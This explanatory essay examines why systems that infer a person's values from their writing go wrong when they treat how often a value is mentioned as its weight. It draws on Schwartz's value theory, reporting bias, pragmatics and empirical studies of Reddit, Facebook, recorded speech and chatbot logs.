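# Why how often a person voices a value is a poor guide to its weight for systems that learn from text

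## What it means to learn a person's values from their writing

A text-based preference learner is a system that estimates what a person values from what they have written or said. Examples include personal assistants that adapt to their user and research programs that process Reddit comments, essays or exported chats. Such systems can make simple mistakes. In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's emails, photos and other Google data. Android Authority's *Gemini can now remember your life, not just answer questions* (2026) reported Google's warning that Gemini might conclude that a user loves golf when the user is only a supportive parent.

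In the golf example, a parent who spends every Saturday beside a golf course takes many pictures of it, and the pictures look much the same whether the parent loves the game or the child who plays it. Text raises the same problem, because the parent will also have written dozens of messages about lifts, fees and tee times. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google white paper that lists this kind of mistake among several known failures, gives an example from email in which the model infers from a receipt that a user enjoys heavy metal, when the tickets were a birthday present for the user's brother. In the golf case, the amount of material makes the wrong conclusion look well supported. How often a person voices a value is different from how much it matters to them, and a learner usually has direct access only to the frequency.

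### Value, weight, endorsement and meta-preference

The psychologist Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, defines a value as a desirable goal that motivates action, holds across situations, and serves as a standard for judging actions, policies and people. Honesty and security fit this definition, but a liking for window seats doesn't, because it concerns only one sort of situation. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) also separates values (what a person considers important) from beliefs (what the person takes to be true) and preferences (what the person picks over something else). Someone may believe that trains are safer than cars, prefer the train, and care about safety. The message "took the train again" is consistent with all three, but it could also reflect a dislike of parking.

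The weight of a value is how much it counts against the person's other values when they conflict, and it shows in what the person would give up. Suppose a nurse spends her Saturdays with her daughter and receives an offer of a job that pays £4,000 a year more but takes the Saturdays. She declines. She declines again at £8,000, and at £12,000 she accepts. The Saturdays are worth somewhere between £8,000 and £12,000 a year to her. If her choices follow a simple weighted sum, each option has the score

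w(family) × family time + w(money) × money,

and she is indifferent when the family time she loses, times its weight, equals the money she gains, times its weight. So w(family) / w(money) is the money she requires divided by the time she surrenders, which is a rate of exchange. Real people are less regular than this (a second lost day each week would probably cost more than the first, and some things people will not sell at any price), but the formula does show what kind of quantity a weight is.

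The formula does not include how often the nurse thinks or talks about money. She may complain about the rent every evening and mention her daughter once a week, but if she complained half as often, she might still take the job at exactly the same salary. Schwartz also separates attention from weight. For a value to shape what someone does, the situation has to activate it, which is a matter of attention, and the person has to consider it important, which is a matter of weight.

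A person can give weight to a value without endorsing it. To endorse a value is to be content, on reflection, to be guided by it. A man who leases a car he can barely afford because the neighbours will see it gives weight to status, but may wish he gave it none. A learner with access to all his messages about the car could estimate that weight correctly and still be wrong about whether he endorses it. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, including how they should change. The man might want to care less about status by the time he is fifty. A medical student might want never to get used to patients' pain, although getting used to it would make the work easier.

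### The Schwartz list and its questionnaire

Much of the research on learning values from text uses Schwartz's list of basic values. The 1992 version has ten values, based on responses to a 56-item questionnaire from 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries, according to *Measuring Value Expressions in Social Media Posts* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025). A refined version, tested on 6,059 people in 10 countries, has 19. The first six descriptions in the table condense Schwartz's own definitions, as reproduced in *SOLAR* (2025), a study of how individuals trade off values. The finer names follow *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, which used the newer questionnaire.

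| Value (list of 10) | What it aims at | In the list of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Same |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Same |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Same |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
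| Conformity | Self-restraint, avoiding conflict | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Keeping up inherited customs | Same |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close by | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The longer list adds face (one's public image) and humility. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Self-direction and stimulation conflict with security, conformity and tradition, while power and achievement conflict with benevolence and universalism. The weight a person gives each value matters when values conflict in this way.

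Researchers usually measure values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate how similar they are to that person, generally from 1 to 6. A self-direction item in *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life* begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him", and a universalism item in *Beyond stone and timber* reads "Looking after the environment is important to them". The short form has 21 items, and the long form has 57, three for each of the 19 values. Researchers average the ratings for each value, then subtract the respondent's overall average. A person who averages 4.2 overall and 5.0 on security therefore scores 0.8 on security, and someone who rates every item 6 gets the same flat profile as someone who rates every item 3.

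Most studies check their text-based estimates against this questionnaire, so its limits matter. It measures relative importance, as a measure of weight must, but people can answer it without giving anything up. Their answers also agree only loosely with the priorities they set by hand. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants moved sliders to set how strongly each value counted in ranking their feeds. For 93.6% of them, the settings correlated positively with their questionnaire answers, but the average correlation was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the gap presumably comes from the task, since what people want to see in a feed depends on their mood and on what the feed contains.

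### Four kinds of learner

The oldest and simplest kind of method is a word-count dictionary. Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (2020), had experts sort candidate words under the ten values and then kept the 1,068 that tended to occur together in real texts. The program gives any text ten scores, one for each value. Each score is the rate at which the text uses the words for that value, adjusted for how many value words it contains overall. The direction of a remark makes no difference, so "dangerous" and "safe" both count towards security, on the reasoning that people who care about security use both words more.

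Other systems have a language model rate passages for values. Epstein and colleagues had GPT-4o rate social media posts from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) applies a similar method to private chats. Its system splits a chat log wherever two hours pass without a message, has a model rate each piece from 1 to 5 on the ten values (with a "no data" option for values that do not come up), and averages the ratings into one profile per relationship. Agreement on such ratings can be low. When Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 people rate posts, the average rank correlation was 0.20 between two people rating the same post and 0.17 between a person and the unadapted GPT-4o. Rank correlation can understate agreement on posts that express few values, and further training on posts where raters agreed raised the model's correlation to 0.29. Even a perfect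 rating would describe only a passage, and inferring a person's values from passages takes a further step.

Most people will encounter systems that learn from their writing in the form of assistants with a memory or profile of the user. Gemini's version draws on emails, photos, searches, YouTube history and past chats. This is far more than the model can process at once, so, as Venkatachary explains, the system searches for the pieces that seem relevant to a request and passes only those to the model. The model then gives a tailored answer, such as a list of restaurants near the user's hotel. The user sees no list of values, and whatever the assistant has inferred about their priorities stays implicit in its suggestions. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft has also added long-term memory to its Copilot assistant.

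The fourth kind is a model that developers fine-tune, or train further, on one person's messages, posts or essays. Yun and colleagues use the term "mimetic models" for systems trained on an individual's data to simulate that individual in new situations. The model produces new text in the person's voice, such as a draft reply to an email. It contains no separate estimate of the person's values to inspect or correct, so if it drafts a refusal where the person would have agreed, they can only notice the bad draft.

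### The frequency proxy

The frequency proxy is the use of a value's share of mentions or words as an estimate of its weight. A mention is one occasion on which a value is voiced, whatever its length. If n(k) is the number of times a person's text mentions value k, the proxy sets

estimated weight of k = n(k) / total mentions of all values.

Someone with 60 comments that touch on security, 30 on self-direction and 10 on tradition gets weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as though security mattered to them six times as much as tradition. A more cautious version keeps only the order of the values.

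Ponizovskiy and colleagues explicitly assume that authors refer more often to the values they consider more important. In *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023) make a similar assumption. They collected 11.4 million comments by some 19,000 Reddit users and had a classifier mark which of the ten values each comment related to. They then added up the marks for each user and divided by the total, assuming the resulting relative frequencies "to be indicative of value preference". Their classifier, like the dictionary, registers whether a value is relevant but not which side the writer takes, so an attack on tradition raises the writer's score for tradition.

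The assumption that people write more about what they value more can be used to compare people. Someone who writes about security more than others do probably cares about it more than they do. The assumption can also be used to compare one person's values, by inferring that someone who writes more about security than about tradition would sacrifice tradition for security. A personal assistant needs this second comparison, which is much harder to support with data because words like "safe" turn up in almost anyone's messages.

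There are several ways to measure how much a person voices a value. In a year of messages, a man might complain about money fifty times, in about ten words each time. He might also write one 900-word letter to a sister he has not spoken to in years, and say once, in a dozen words, that he would sooner burn the farm down than sell it. Money ranks first by number of mentions, his sister by number of words (900 against roughly 500 for money), and the farm by vividness. Vividness is not strictly a measure of frequency, but a learner can rely on it in the same way. None of the three rankings shows which of these things he would give up to keep another.

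Different kinds of emphasis affect different systems. The Reddit profiles depend on the number of mentions and the dictionary on the number of words, while vivid writing can affect a model that rates how strongly a passage expresses a value. Koo and colleagues deliberately give more weight to a value discussed at length than to one mentioned in passing. But they average the ratings for each value separately, so length affects how much each conversation counts toward the score for tradition without by itself raising tradition above security. A value that comes up in only one conversation and gets a 5 there ends with a 5, however long that conversation is.

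Measuring people's values by how often they voice them is tempting partly because it requires little new data. Ponizovskiy and colleagues worked with over 525 million words by 182,197 authors, nearly all of it text that already existed. By comparison, the value profiles in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) required 959 people to answer 57 questions each. Doing without questions also avoids respondent fatigue and some of the biases of self-report, and it lets researchers study people who have died.

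Text-based profiles often look right to the people they describe. Koo and colleagues asked 18 participants, before showing them any results, in which of two relationships they expressed a given value more. Excluding neutral answers, their choices matched the system's 71.2% of the time. However, the questions covered only the largest differences the system had found, and a difference between two relationships doesn't show how much weight a person gives the value. Yun and colleagues had 20 people chat with a bot over several weeks, then had a language model use the chat logs to fill in the 57-item questionnaire as each person would. Thirteen of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yet 15 preferred the chart of their values based on their own answers to the model's chart when they compared the two without knowing which was which.

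## Why the most important value need not fill the most text

The amount a person writes about a value depends on how many occasions arise for voicing it, how often the person takes them, and how long each mention is. An opportunity is an occasion on which voicing the value would have been natural, such as a friend asking why you turned down a job. For each value k,

expected words on k = O(k) × p(k) × L(k),

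where O(k) is the number of opportunities, p(k) is the chance that the person voices the value at any one of them, and L(k) is the average number of words per mention. Without L(k), the formula gives the expected number of mentions.

A value's weight is not a term in the formula, so it can affect the total only by making the person more likely to speak up when the value is relevant, which raises p(k), or inclined to say more, which raises L(k). The opportunities to voice the value come mostly from the person's job, correspondents and apps. Treating these opportunities as fixed is a simplification, because people choose some of their circumstances with their values in mind, but they don't choose how often a situation comes up within them, such as a customer asking an awkward question.

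A value's share of the words equals its weight only if

O(k) × p(k) × L(k) = c × w(k),

with the same constant c for every value. The simplest way to meet this condition is for all values to have equally many opportunities and equally long mentions, and for the chance of voicing each one to be proportional to its weight. Otherwise the differences have to cancel out. A value that comes up a tenth as often as another of equal weight would need ten times as many words per opportunity, and there is no reason to expect people to compensate like that. Office work brings up deadlines and targets every day whether or not the worker cares much about them. A learner that relies only on the order of the values needs less, since the word totals just have to fall in the same order as the weights, but even this can fail badly.

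### A worked example

Suppose a sales manager mentions three values in her messages over a year. She mentions achievement constantly because her job involves targets and reviews. She mentions the environment when her family plans a holiday or discusses a new car. She mentions honesty about twenty times, usually because a customer has asked about a fault.

| Value | Weight | Opportunities | Chance of voicing | Words per mention | Total words | Share of words | Words per opportunity |
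|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.2 | 400 | 0.5 | 30 | 6,000 | 75% | 15 |
| Honesty | 0.5 | 20 | 0.25 | 40 | 200 | 2.5% | 10 |
| Environment | 0.3 | 60 | 0.5 | 60 | 1,800 | 22.5% | 30 |

Her values in order of weight are honesty, the environment and achievement, and word count ranks them in exactly the reverse order. The frequency proxy gives achievement nearly four times its true weight and honesty only a twentieth. Counting mentions instead of words is slightly less accurate, because her 200 mentions of achievement, 30 of the environment and 5 of honesty give shares of 85%, 13% and 2%.

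One fix is to divide each value's word count by the number of opportunities to voice it, so that achievement gets no credit merely for coming up at work. This gives 15 words per opportunity for achievement, 10 for honesty and 30 for the environment. The environment now correctly ranks above achievement, but honesty still comes last, because the manager voices it at only a quarter of her opportunities.

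To make the word shares match her weights within the same 8,000 words, she would have to write 4,000 words about honesty and 1,600 about achievement. That is 200 words for each opportunity to mention honesty and 4 for each opportunity to mention achievement, a ratio of fifty to one, although she gives honesty only two and a half times the weight.

### Two people behind the same text

A learner that knew every opportunity, every mention and every length would still not know the manager's weights. To see why, write the number of words per opportunity as

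p(k) × L(k) = r(k) × w(k),

where r(k) is her readiness to talk about the value: how many words she produces per opportunity for each unit of weight. The learner can observe the left side, but it has no way to split the right side into its two parts.

Suppose she has a colleague with the same opportunities, who voices each value as often and at the same length as she does. He puts a weight of 0.6 on achievement, 0.1 on honesty and 0.3 on the environment.

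| Value | Words per opportunity | Manager: weight × readiness | Colleague: weight × readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 15 | 0.2 × 75 | 0.6 × 25 |
| Honesty | 10 | 0.5 × 20 | 0.1 × 100 |
| Environment | 30 | 0.3 × 100 | 0.3 × 100 |

Both of them write 6,000 words on achievement, 200 on honesty and 1,800 on the environment. She rarely talks about honesty but would lose a bonus before misleading a customer, while he talks about it readily when the subject comes up but would mislead the customer for the bonus. Any set of positive weights can produce these same counts with a suitable choice of r(k), so the counts do not identify the weights. Ten more years of messages would not help if both people carried on as before, because all the totals would grow in proportion.

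A learner needs an assumption to get from counts to weights. The frequency proxy assumes that opportunities multiplied by readiness is the same for every value. Dividing by opportunities requires a weaker assumption, that readiness is the same for every value, but this is still false for the manager. The argument applies only to counts. Even a single message in which she describes turning down the bonus is direct evidence of a trade-off, which a learner can use if it understands the message.

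The formula also helps explain why comparing the weight two people give the same value is easier than comparing the weights one person gives different values. If two people have the same opportunities to talk about honesty and are equally ready to take them, any difference in their word totals reflects a difference in weight. Comparing one person's values requires that person to be about equally ready to talk about each, but honesty and achievement are very different things to talk about.

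### Talkative people, long explanations and bursts

If someone writes three times as much about everything, each topic's share of their words stays the same, so general talkativeness doesn't distort a profile based on one person's shares. It does matter when a learner pools several people's writing, as it might with a shared family account, because the most talkative member's concerns will look like the household's. People also write more in some settings than in others. If the manager sends customers long, careful emails and answers her family with a thumbs-up, the values that come up at work will take up a larger share of her text.

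Some values also take longer to explain. A message about achievement can be as short as "Hit target again", but explaining to relatives why you would rather spend two days on trains than fly to Lisbon takes a paragraph. If the manager could make her environmental points in 30 words instead of 60, the environment's share of her text would fall from 22.5% to about 13%, even though she would care just as much. The length of an explanation depends largely on how unfamiliar the position is to the reader, so a vegetarian has little to explain to other vegetarians.

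Counting mentions instead of words removes the effect of length, but mentions come in bursts. In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (2000), Church split news-agency articles in half and checked whether words from the first half appeared again in the second. In Associated Press articles from 1990, "hostages" appeared in the second half of about 1.5% of all articles, but in 56% of those that had used it in the first half.

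The effect was even larger for the surname of the Panamanian leader Manuel Noriega, which appeared in about 600 of every 100,000 articles. If a second appearance were independent of the first, about 4 in 100,000 would contain it twice. Church found about 450. A word's chance of recurring depended on its content and hardly at all on how common it was overall. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally common, yet 27% of the articles with "Kennedy" in the first half used it again in the second, against 5% for "except". Words like "promotion" or "lied" carry a topic much as "Kennedy" does, so they probably cluster in personal messages too, although the study covered only news.

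Bursts make any one year's count much less reliable, even though the expected number of mentions stays the same. If the manager's twenty opportunities to mention honesty were independent, the chance that she never mentioned it all year would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If the opportunities instead came in four disputes of five messages each, and in each dispute she mentioned honesty in every message or not at all, she would still average five mentions a year, but the chance of a year with none would be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. In roughly one year in five she would mention honesty ten times, and a learner might count those mentions as ten separate pieces of evidence even though they came from two disputes.

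### What goes without saying

One likely reason the manager would pass up three-quarters of her chances to voice the value that matters most to her is that her readers already know she holds it. The philosopher Grice (1975) proposed in *Logic and Conversation* that people in conversation rely on shared expectations, or maxims, about what each of them should contribute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, his maxim of quantity is to be as informative as the conversation requires and no more. If the manager's colleagues take her honesty for granted, "I told the customer the truth" gives them no information. Values that a whole group shares go unsaid for the same reason. Two doctors discussing a patient's dose do not remind each other that the patient's life matters, so a program that measured their values by counting words could give the dose more weight than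 the patient's life.

The maxim describes a tendency, not a strict rule. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, point out that Grice doubted the second part, and that speakers often say more than they need to, for example by asking for "the red cup" when there is only one cup. Their experiments suggest that stating the obvious can make readers think it is unusual. When people read "John went grocery shopping. He paid the cashier!", they tended to infer that John does not usually pay. By the same reasoning, "I was honest with the customer!" might make a reader wonder whether the speaker is honest with other customers.

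The emphasis seems to matter more than the statement itself. Kravtchenko and Demberg found the inference far less likely without an exclamation mark or a phrase that drew attention to the remark. Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Hey, guess what*, using 575 participants and 450 sets of everyday events. In one short dialogue, a speaker reports that a friend named Anahita thanked her boss. Some participants read nothing further, some also read "She meant it", and others read "And hey, guess what, she meant it!" They all rated how likely Anahita generally is to mean it when she thanks her boss.

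For the typical events, the emphatic version led people to think the behaviour was unusual for the person, especially where that reflected badly on them. The plain version made the behaviour seem more usual. Chi and colleagues suggest that the long backstories in the 2022 experiments, which discussed what was typical, may have made readers suspicious. If the finding carries over to values, the manager could say plainly, without arousing suspicion, that she had been honest, so her silence is better explained by her having no need to say it. However, both studies tested what readers infer, not what writers leave out.

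In their 2013 paper *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme give direct evidence about what writers leave out. They call the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them "reporting bias". In counts of phrases from about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 0.7 million and "hugged" 0.6 million. Motorcycles crashed far more often per mile than planes, but the text contained more than twice as many references to plane crashes as to motorcycle crashes.

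Punctuality is the example closest to a value. "Was late" appeared about 369,000 times and "was on time" about 24,000 times. A person who arrives on time for two hundred days and late on three will probably write about the three, perhaps with an apology each time. Someone who saw only those messages would think the person was often late. A learner would make a similar mistake if it took the lack of messages about the other two hundred days as a sign that the person didn't care about punctuality.

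Gordon and Van Durme also suggest that the more people value something, the more likely they are to mention it even when it is unsurprising, which would make frequency a better guide to importance. Reports of forest fires give the number of homes destroyed but not the number of chipmunks killed. People often describe someone's hair as brown, although brown hair is common, because they care about appearance. But people are less likely to mention something they can take for granted. A person will probably say a lot about an important value that is under threat, because they care about it and cannot take it for granted. If the value is important but secure, the two effects oppose each other, and the amount of text depends on which is stronger.

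Writers can reveal a value without stating it. Gordon and Van Durme note that writers reveal common knowledge in what they presuppose, as when "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. Similarly, "I nearly told him the part was new" implies that the writer thinks she ought not to lie, though it contains no word for honesty. A dictionary of value words would probably miss this, but a learner that can interpret the whole sentence might catch it. Some methods of correcting for frequency depend on catching such remarks.

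### Whether larger models fill in what people leave out

The programs that Gordon and Van Durme discussed mostly collected and counted statements. Language models also learn patterns across statements, so they can sometimes infer facts that hardly anyone writes down. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, by comparing the scores they gave to human actions with how often people perform them. The models' scores were more accurate than raw phrase counts for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating. But they overestimated rare events such as dying even more than the phrase counts did, and they were less accurate overall.

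Larger models that reason before answering have a better sense of what is ordinary. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) had twelve models rate generics, statements about a kind of thing such as "tigers have stripes". Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters rated most properties as mildly striking, however common they were, whereas the larger and reasoning models rated common properties as clearly unremarkable. Chi and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared 28 model set-ups with people's judgements of which events are typical. Only GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored above 0.4 for both typical events (0.43) and unusual ones (0.51), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was also the only set-up to give the same answer more than 80% of the time for both kinds of event when the question changed from people in general to named people in a dialogue. Newer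 models probably do better still.

It is less clear that size alone is responsible. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on images and their captions. Captions rarely mention how many objects there are, where they are relative to each other, what is absent, or what happened before or after. The researchers tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to captions, with training sets of 80 million to 2 billion examples. More training and more parameters did not make the models better at judging spatial relations or what happened before or after. Negation improved very slightly, and counting improved slowly. Some commercial models, including GPT-4o and o1, did much better on most of these tests, but their developers do not publish the training data, so the results cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of better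 captions.

Kamath and colleagues found that people supplied missing information much more often when asked for it. Under standard captioning instructions, people mentioned what was absent from the picture in 2 of every 100 captions. When the instructions asked for this, they did so in 52. Statements about before and after rose from 2 to 44. Requiring longer captions only produced more of the details people already tended to include. If personal writing works the same way, another year of the manager's messages would mostly add more about her targets.

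Even with better general knowledge, a model could not always tell how much a particular person values honesty. A model can learn that everyone breathes, although few people write about it, because the fact holds for everyone and other text implies it. How much the sales manager cares about honesty is a fact about her alone. A model that knows honest people seldom mention their honesty would not take her 200 words as a sign of indifference. But her colleague also wrote 200 words, so the model would have the same grounds for thinking honesty matters to him.

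## How closely word counts match the values people hold

The sales manager is an invented case, and real people's word counts might match their values more closely than hers do. Researchers have tested this mostly by giving people a Schwartz values questionnaire and correlating their results with scores from their writing. Most of these studies compare people with each other, and few have measured whether one person's values can be ranked correctly from their text.

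### Early studies of Reddit posts, essays and Facebook

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (*Understanding Individuals' Personal Values from Social Media Word Use*, 2014) compared the posts of 799 Reddit users with the users' answers to the 21-item questionnaire. They merged the ten values into five broader ones, such as self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism) and self-enhancement (power and achievement). They took up to 1,000 recent posts and comments from each user, about 20,000 words on average, and counted words in dozens of general categories such as family, anger and work.

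The strongest correlation between a word category and a value was 0.18, between "inclusive" words such as "with" and "we" and self-transcendence. People who valued openness to change swore more, and people who valued self-enhancement wrote more about work. Only the link with work resembles judging a value by how often a person mentions it, because "we" and "damn" do not mention a value. A learner can apparently learn something about people's values from their style as well as their topics.

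When Chen and colleagues combined all the categories, their predictions correlated with the questionnaire at 0.35 to 0.41 and explained 14% to 18% of the variation between people. Some of this is probably luck, because with about 50 categories and 799 people, an ordinary regression would explain about 6% of the variation even if the words were irrelevant. They report testing on people outside the fitted sample only for a second, simpler task, in which a program had to separate people above the median on a value from people below it. Given one person from each group, the program picked the person above the median 56% to 61% of the time, depending on the value, compared with 50% for guessing.

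A year later, for *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues had 767 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives. The participants also wrote about what they had done in the past week and filled in a 57-item Schwartz survey. A program grouped words that tended to occur together in the values essays into 16 themes, including religion, empathy and work.

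Although people were describing their values on request, eight of the 16 themes had no link to any Schwartz value that explained even 1% of the variation. The religion theme had stronger links, rising with tradition and falling with self-direction. Boyd and colleagues then counted the same theme words in the Facebook updates of 130,828 people, of whom 1,260 had taken the survey. The links between themes and survey scores were even weaker, as expected from people who were not trying to list their values.

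The words in the Personal Values Dictionary, the word-count program from 2020, were chosen from the start to fit Schwartz's theory. Ponizovskiy and colleagues tested the program on the Mechanical Turk essays and on the updates of 1,339 Facebook users. The table gives the correlation between how often people used the words for a value and how important they rated it.

| Value | Essays | Facebook |
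|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Universalism | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Self-direction | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Hedonism | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Benevolence | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Achievement | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Stimulation | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Conformity | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| Security | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Power | −0.02 | −0.04 |

Ponizovskiy and colleagues summarise their results as correlations of 0.1 to 0.4 between word counts and people's ratings for seven of the ten values, but no value's word count correlated above 0.31 with its own rating. Word counts for power, security and conformity did not track their ratings in either set of texts, and those for benevolence did not on Facebook. People who used more security words on Facebook did not rate security higher than others did, but they did rate self-direction higher (0.14). Benevolence words correlated more with ratings of tradition (0.17) and conformity (0.15)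 than with ratings of benevolence. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suspect that people talk less about values that others disapprove of, such as power, and advertise approved ones.

The dictionary counts words the same way whether a writer is for or against a value. To test whether this explained the poor results, Ponizovskiy and colleagues adjusted the essay scores for words such as "not", "very" and "but". The average correlation fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.14.

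A better explanation is that the scores are unstable. Among 1,235 bloggers who posted in both 2003 and 2004, the correlation between one year's relative scores and the next year's averaged 0.32, ranging from 0.16 for power to 0.63 for tradition. If a measure's correlation with itself is 0.32, its correlation with a perfect measure of a stable value can be at most √0.32, or about 0.57. Correcting for this would raise a correlation of 0.10 to about 0.18 (0.10 / 0.57), so instability explains some of the shortfall, but not most of it.

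Word counts matched questionnaire scores only weakly even in life stories, which might seem a richer source than status updates because people choose which events to tell and what to make of them. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022) applied the same dictionary to short accounts of events in people's lives. In the first study, 106 psychology students in New Zealand described a positive experience and a great challenge, and the average correlation between their word counts and questionnaire scores was 0.07. It was 0.12 in a second study of 152 people, and 0.01 when 150 people instead made up stories about ambiguous prompts, a method psychologists use to bring out unstated motives.

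Benevolence ranked first in both the texts and the questionnaires. Achievement was more prominent in the life stories than in the ratings, probably because memorable episodes often involve proving oneself. Asking people about a great challenge gave them an opportunity to voice achievement that asking about a quiet afternoon would not have.

### What a correlation of 0.3 means for one person

A correlation of 0.3 is about the best in the table. Suppose that text scores and true weights both follow a bell curve and correlate at r. If a learner takes two people at random and guesses that the one who writes more about a value also gives it more weight, the chance of being right is

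1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

For r = 0.3 this is about 60%, and for r = 0.1 it is about 53%.

The same formula applies to two values of one person if the correlation holds across that person's values. Ten values make 45 pairs. At r = 0.3, a learner that ranked the values by word count would order about 27 of the pairs correctly, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. It would identify the person's most important value about one time in five, compared with one in ten by guessing. If an assistant used this ranking to choose between a safe holiday and an exciting one, it would choose wrongly about 40% of the time.

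However, the correlations in the table do not guarantee even this much, because they depend only on differences between people. Suppose everyone's messages contained an extra hundred security words a year, from forwarded bank alerts or from telling each other to drive safely. The correlation between security words and security ratings would not change, but security might come first in everyone's profile, including the profiles of people who care least about it.

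Ponizovskiy and colleagues tested how well text reflects the order of each person's own values by correlating the person's ten text scores with their ten survey scores. Much of the agreement arose because most people rate benevolence high and power low, so the average person's profile fits almost anyone fairly well. The second column below shows the agreement that remained after they removed the average profile. For comparison, they cite a 2014 study by Dobewall and colleagues, in which someone close to each participant rated that participant's values.

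| Source of the profile | Agreement with self-ratings | After removing the average profile |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook updates | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Essays about values | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Ratings by someone close | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The Facebook figure of 0.10 is an average over people who differed widely (the standard deviation was 0.38). If the individual figures follow a bell curve, about 40% were negative. For those people, the average person's profile would have been a better guide than the dictionary's adjustments based on their own words.

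### How much people talk about morality

Another way to test whether people talk more about what matters more to them is to see how often they mention something they consistently consider important, such as morality. People in many cultures rank moral values near the top of their priorities and judge each other largely by moral character. Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, first asked 581 Americans how much of their daily conversation touched on morality. The average estimate, over several ways of asking, was 21.5%.

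Atari and colleagues then studied recordings from four earlier projects, in which 542 other people had carried a phone app that recorded short snippets of sound throughout the day. They included cancer patients and their partners, recently separated adults, people on a meditation course, and older adults. Trained coders read 50,961 transcribed snippets and found moral content in 4.7%. For a third study, the researchers trained a language model on posts that coders had labelled and applied it to 111,886 private Facebook posts, of which it marked 2.2% as moral. The coders' standard was fairly generous, at least for speech, since they counted "I love you too sweet pea" as an expression of care.

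The gap between 21.5% and 4.7% may be smaller than it looks, because people estimated a share of conversations while the coders judged short snippets. If conversations were five snippets long and each snippet had an independent 4.7% chance of containing a moral remark, about 21% of conversations would contain one (1 − 0.953⁵). Moral remarks probably cluster, as other topics do, so conversations would have to be longer than that for the figures to match. Atari and colleagues suggest that people may also overestimate the share because a few memorable moral conversations come to mind easily.

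About 95% of the recorded talk had no moral content. A system that judged a value's weight by how often people voice it would therefore give morality very little weight. Atari and colleagues take seriously the possibility that morality matters less in daily life than philosophers and ordinary people suppose, but they stress that talk is only one part of moral life. They did not measure how important morality was to the people they recorded. A person who never considers shoplifting has no reason to bring up theft.

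Some moral concerns are also easier to detect in text than others. In *Moral Concerns Are Differentially Observable in Language* (2021), Kennedy and colleagues compared people's Facebook posts with their answers to a questionnaire on moral concerns. Purity was the easiest concern to detect from the posts, and fairness was the hardest. Yet fairness and cheating made up 47.5% of the moral content that Atari and colleagues found on Facebook, more than any other concern. These results can both hold if nearly everyone complains about unfair treatment, because the complaints would take up a lot of text but do little to distinguish the people who care most about fairness.

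### A month of chat with a language model

Unlike the dictionary, a language model can interpret sentences, so it might be expected to do much better. Yun and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 20 people in their twenties. Each person chatted with a bot called Day, which was instructed to behave like a curious friend but had no instructions to ask about values. They sent an average of 159 messages each over about 24 days. The model filled in the questionnaire for each person, answering on its scale of 1 to 6 and giving a reason for each answer.

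The model gave the same answer as the person 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Its value scores had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with the questionnaire. That figure is not comparable with the dictionary's much lower ones, because Yun and colleagues calculated it from results aggregated by value. It therefore doesn't measure how accurately the model ranked each person's values, and part of the agreement could come from predicting what young people generally value.

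The results for single values show that near-agreement can be misleading. For self-direction in thought, the model came within one point 75% of the time but scored only 0.01 on weighted kappa, a measure where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Presumably almost everyone rated this value high, so any high guess came close. The model did best on humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41) and badly on wealth (0.11), the security of society (0.08) and face (0.07). It tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition.

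One participant, a doctoral student whom Yun and colleagues call P6, gave a 5 to the item about wanting his country to be secure and stable. The model gave it a 2. P6 had never mentioned the subject in his 70 messages, the fewest of anyone in the study, and the model explained its score in his voice, writing that this was "not really something I think about". When he read this, P6 half agreed, saying, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues regard this as a case of automation bias, in which a fluent explanation leads someone to doubt their own view.

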